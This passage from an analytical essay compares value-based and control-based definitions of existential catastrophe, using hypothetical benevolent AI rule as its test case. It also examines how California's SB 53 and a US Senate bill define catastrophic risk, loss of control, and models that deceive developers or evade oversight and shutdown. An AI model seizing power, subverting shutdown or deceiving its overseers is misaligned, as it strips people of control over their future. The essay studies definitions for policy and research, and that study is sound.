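How much either charge matters depends on what people use the definition for. People setting priorities among risks care about how much they would lose, so the value-based definition suits them better. But the charity in the example didn't need a definition, because it could compare the two projects by estimating what each would do to the future. Arepo argues that this is true in general. Two events in the same category may differ greatly in how likely they are, how much they raise the chance of extinction and how easily anyone could prevent them, so people have to estimate expected value anyway.

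A category is still useful as a shortcut when estimates are poor, which they usually are. But a value-based shortcut assumes people already know what they value. Ord would leave that question to the Long Reflection, after humanity has made itself safe. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it is. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out most kinds of good future. Ord can start with those. But benevolent AI rule isn't among them, so anyone deciding today whether to spend money preventing it has to take a position on values before the Long Reflection.

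A control-based shortcut has an advantage here, because people who keep control can still change course if they change their minds about what they value. But someone with a purely value-based definition can accept that too.

To answer a forecasting question that uses a value-based definition, people must predict what will happen and judge how good it will be, but they give a single number for both. A control-based question can leave out the judgement, which makes it easier to pool answers from people with different values. However, the pooled number doesn't show how bad they think the outcome would be.

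Both kinds of definition suffer from vague wording. Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions don't specify how severe a loss has to be, how likely it has to be to last, or how probable a danger must be before it counts as an existential risk. Two analysts could carefully apply the same definition and produce different lists of existential risks. Definitions by lost influence have similar gaps, but these are easier to fill with facts. Researchers could ask survey respondents whether any government or popular vote could still shut down the most powerful AI systems. Respondents couldn't use a fact of that sort to judge when half of the future's value had been lost, because they would first need to agree on a scale of value.

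The press can misreport even a carefully defined forecast. Cremer and Kemp report that news outlets have repeatedly described Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of human extinction. If a forecaster's estimate also counted benevolent AI rule as an existential catastrophe, the same mistake could lead readers to think she expected extinction in futures where she expected people to thrive.

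### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legal thresholds need wording that officials can apply quickly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines by combining lost control with measurable harm.

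AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

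An AI that took over the world without hurting anyone would mostly fall outside this definition. However, the law counts intangible property, so a developer might argue that losing control of a model worth more than $1 billion was enough to meet the definition. Humanity's loss of power over its future would then be a catastrophe in law only because a company had lost property. The definition also requires a single incident, so it is a poor fit for the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which might never involve one.

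The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, AGORA shows that a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This clause could give early warning of an AI that seeks to rule, whether it is kind or cruel. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That is too little time to determine whether an AI has changed the next billion years for the better.

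A 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal relies more heavily on control. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes an AI that pursues goals its designers didn't intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

If the harm condition applies only to that last item, a kind AI that seized power against its designers' wishes would meet the definition. But "otherwise" could imply that the earlier items are also examples of harmful behaviour, in which case a kind AI might not meet it. On either reading, the definition wouldn't cover an AI that its designers built to rule and that ruled as they intended, although everyone else would have lost just as much power.

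Developers' policies often set thresholds by what a model could do. Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's commitment to assess capabilities that could help an AI system "undermine human control". Such a threshold applies equally to benevolent and malicious models with the same capabilities. This is sensible because engineers can test many of a model's abilities before release but can't yet reliably verify its aims.

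Rules for developers should therefore refer to control, with a condition about harm or capability that excludes trivial failures. This supports control-based definitions of existential catastrophe less than it might seem to. A speed limit is useful because police can measure speed, but speeding is not the same as crashing. SB 53 can apply to an incident that injures 51 people, and its drafters did not need to decide what would ruin humanity's long-term future.

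### Speaking to people with different values

In public debate, a definition also has to make sense to people who don't share its author's moral views. Cremer and Kemp argue that the leading definitions of existential risk fail this test because they grew out of what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (which sees value in developing beyond present human limits) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future often matter most in deciding what to do). Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to letting it decide which risks the whole world should worry about.

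Ord's word "potential" seems to avoid this by letting everyone fill in their own ideal, but Cremer and Kemp reply that *The Precipice* fills it in for them, with a long and admiring account of settling space. The book also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they think someone who cared most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect. It openly ties a good future to technological maturity, so critics can see that ideal and reject it, while a vaguer word can imply the same ideal without even its author noticing.

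This is a good criticism of treating "potential" as a neutral word, but it doesn't show that value-based definitions must be techno-utopian. Greaves's formula works with any account of value that lets people compare futures and average over them. If someone using the formula gave no weight to settling other planets, the happy Earth would no longer count as a catastrophe.

The criticism also applies to definitions by lost control. People dispute the ideal of collective self-rule, as in the arguments over Sparrow's view, and the word "human" adds another difficulty. In a comment on Arepo's post, a reader called Fai objects that terms like "humanity" and "future people" make readers forget other sentient beings, and compares them with "mankind", which many people stopped using because it seemed to leave women out. A definition based on *human* control has a stronger form of this problem, because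 it gives animals and digital minds no share in the control that matters, even if they make up nearly everyone whose life will go well or badly.

People agree much more about extinction, though for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of future lives. She and a total utilitarian could support the same policy on asteroids, but they might disagree completely about a small, contented world under a permanent AI ruler.

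### Definitions without value words

Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that such a definition might have advantages, and she gives two possible reasons. The first is that it could make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of good and bad. The second is that descriptive and evaluative definitions work differently when people disagree about values.

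Greaves doubts that either reason is strong enough. Scientists don't need a value-free definition of existential catastrophe, because they can study particular events that might be catastrophes. For example, a computer scientist could investigate whether AI would make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, and wouldn't have to say how bad that would be. The research could stay descriptive even though the evaluative concept would explain why it was worth doing.

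A descriptive definition doesn't remove disagreements about value either. If two people define existential catastrophe by lost control, they can agree that benevolent AI rule is one and still disagree about how bad it is. If they define it by lost value, they agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about whether benevolent AI rule is one. Greaves doesn't think either conversation is clearly more useful. The word "catastrophe" arguably favors the lost-value definition slightly, because most people assume that a catastrophe is very bad, and a descriptive definition conflicts with that ordinary meaning.

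She is more sympathetic to a partial version of the idea, which she calls "going descriptive". Someone starts with an evaluative definition, then replaces or supplements its value words with a description of the cases they believe matter most in practice. Her main example is the condition that an existential catastrophe must be permanent. The new definition is more informative but usually covers fewer cases. It also depends on its author's beliefs about values and facts, so someone with different beliefs might think it was very different from the original.

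A control-based definition can work this way. Someone who cares about the value of the future may define existential catastrophe in terms of control because they believe that permanently losing control is how people are most likely to lose that value. The definition would misclassify an imaginary benevolent AI, but that is no more an objection to it than going off in harmless stage fog is an objection to a smoke alarm.

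Adding a condition to a value-based definition has a different effect from replacing its value words. An added condition, such as permanence or lost control, can only remove cases. Adding both would give something like "a permanent loss of most expected value through humanity's loss of control". This would never count benevolent AI rule as a catastrophe, but it would miss the free dystopia, where humans do terrible things while fully in charge. Replacing the value words with lost control would also miss the free dystopia, but it would newly count benevolent AI rule as a catastrophe.

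If control is only a stand-in for value, the definition depends on the belief that AI rule would nearly always go badly. If researchers learned to read a powerful AI's aims and found them good and stable, someone who used control as a stand-in should rewrite the definition. Anyone who still called that AI's rule an existential catastrophe would be valuing self-government for its own sake, and would have to defend giving it such great weight.

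California's law shows how a stand-in definition can be kept under review. According to AGORA, the law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough guide to which models are dangerous, so the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 2027, whether to change the definition. The department must consider how easily outsiders could verify that the definition applies. Nobody has a similar duty to check whether "loss of control" still picks out the futures that people should fear.

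### Possible repairs

Forecasters could avoid choosing a single definition by giving a separate probability for each outcome: extinction, permanent AI rule under which people live well, permanent AI rule under which they live badly, and humans wasting the future by themselves. Readers could then add up the probabilities of the outcomes they regard as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp recommend a related division of labour, in which philosophers study the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society while risk analysts study how likely extinction and global disasters are. They suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

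A list makes misunderstandings less likely and would make it harder for newspapers to report benevolent AI rule as extinction. But somebody has to choose the entries, and "live well" is already a value judgement. A mediocre AI ruler might fit neither of the entries for AI rule. A list of only those futures that nearly every moral theory rejects would leave out benevolent AI rule because people disagree about it, but that disagreement is not evidence that such rule would be harmless.

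Adding a condition about intention or consent, as Carlsmith does, answers part of each objection. A control-based definition would no longer count it as a catastrophe when people knowingly chose an AI ruler and were glad of it. An AI that seized power could no longer claim success just by promising good results, because the seizure itself would count against it. But if people freely chose an AI that went on to waste nearly everything, a definition based only on unchosen loss of control would not count that as a catastrophe.

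A capable AI or its developer could also manufacture consent. Courts can check legal authority more easily, but requiring it instead of consent could exempt a lawful handover of power that hardly anyone had understood. A treaty on AI takeover could have this problem if it included an exclusion like the one in SB 53, which leaves risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk.

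Some writers prefer separate terms for different outcomes. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post, discusses a 2020 podcast interview with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. According to the post, Critch uses "existential risk" only for extinction and "societal-scale risks" for other very bad outcomes. He thinks people can agree much more easily on what extinction is than on which futures are as bad as extinction. He also doesn't want researchers who work on the other outcomes to split over whether those outcomes count as existential.

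Critch and his co-author David Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, and humanity couldn't stop it. The term applies both to the AI in the base case and to one that kills everyone, so people can discuss how to prevent prepotent AI, or whether they should, without first deciding whether all of it would be catastrophic.

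*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because writers on the subject use their terms loosely. The paper shows the same looseness when it describes Carlsmith as offering no definition of existential risk and as concentrating on disempowerment that ends in extinction. He gives a working definition in terms of lost value and doesn't require extinction.

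The narrower word is clearer, but it leaves permanent tyranny without a name of its own. "Societal-scale risk" could cover both a tyranny that lasts a million years and a harm that society recovers from in ten years. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is a strange word for events that don't end anyone's existence, but she replies that a better word for the broad concept would still need a definition. Anyone writing that definition would soon have to decide again whether benevolent AI rule counts. The narrow word has a hard case too, since people could disagree about whether humanity had died out if everyone had become a digital copy of their own mind.

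The remaining fix is to report two probabilities side by side, one for each kind of definition, as the pair of survey questions suggested earlier would allow. Then neither kind becomes the default just because a survey used its wording.

But two numbers aren't enough to choose a policy when they support different ones, as in the earlier choice between a permanent ban and a technical breakthrough. A legislature has to decide, because a law needs one trigger. Someone still has to judge how much each kind of loss matters, though at least they would have to do it openly.
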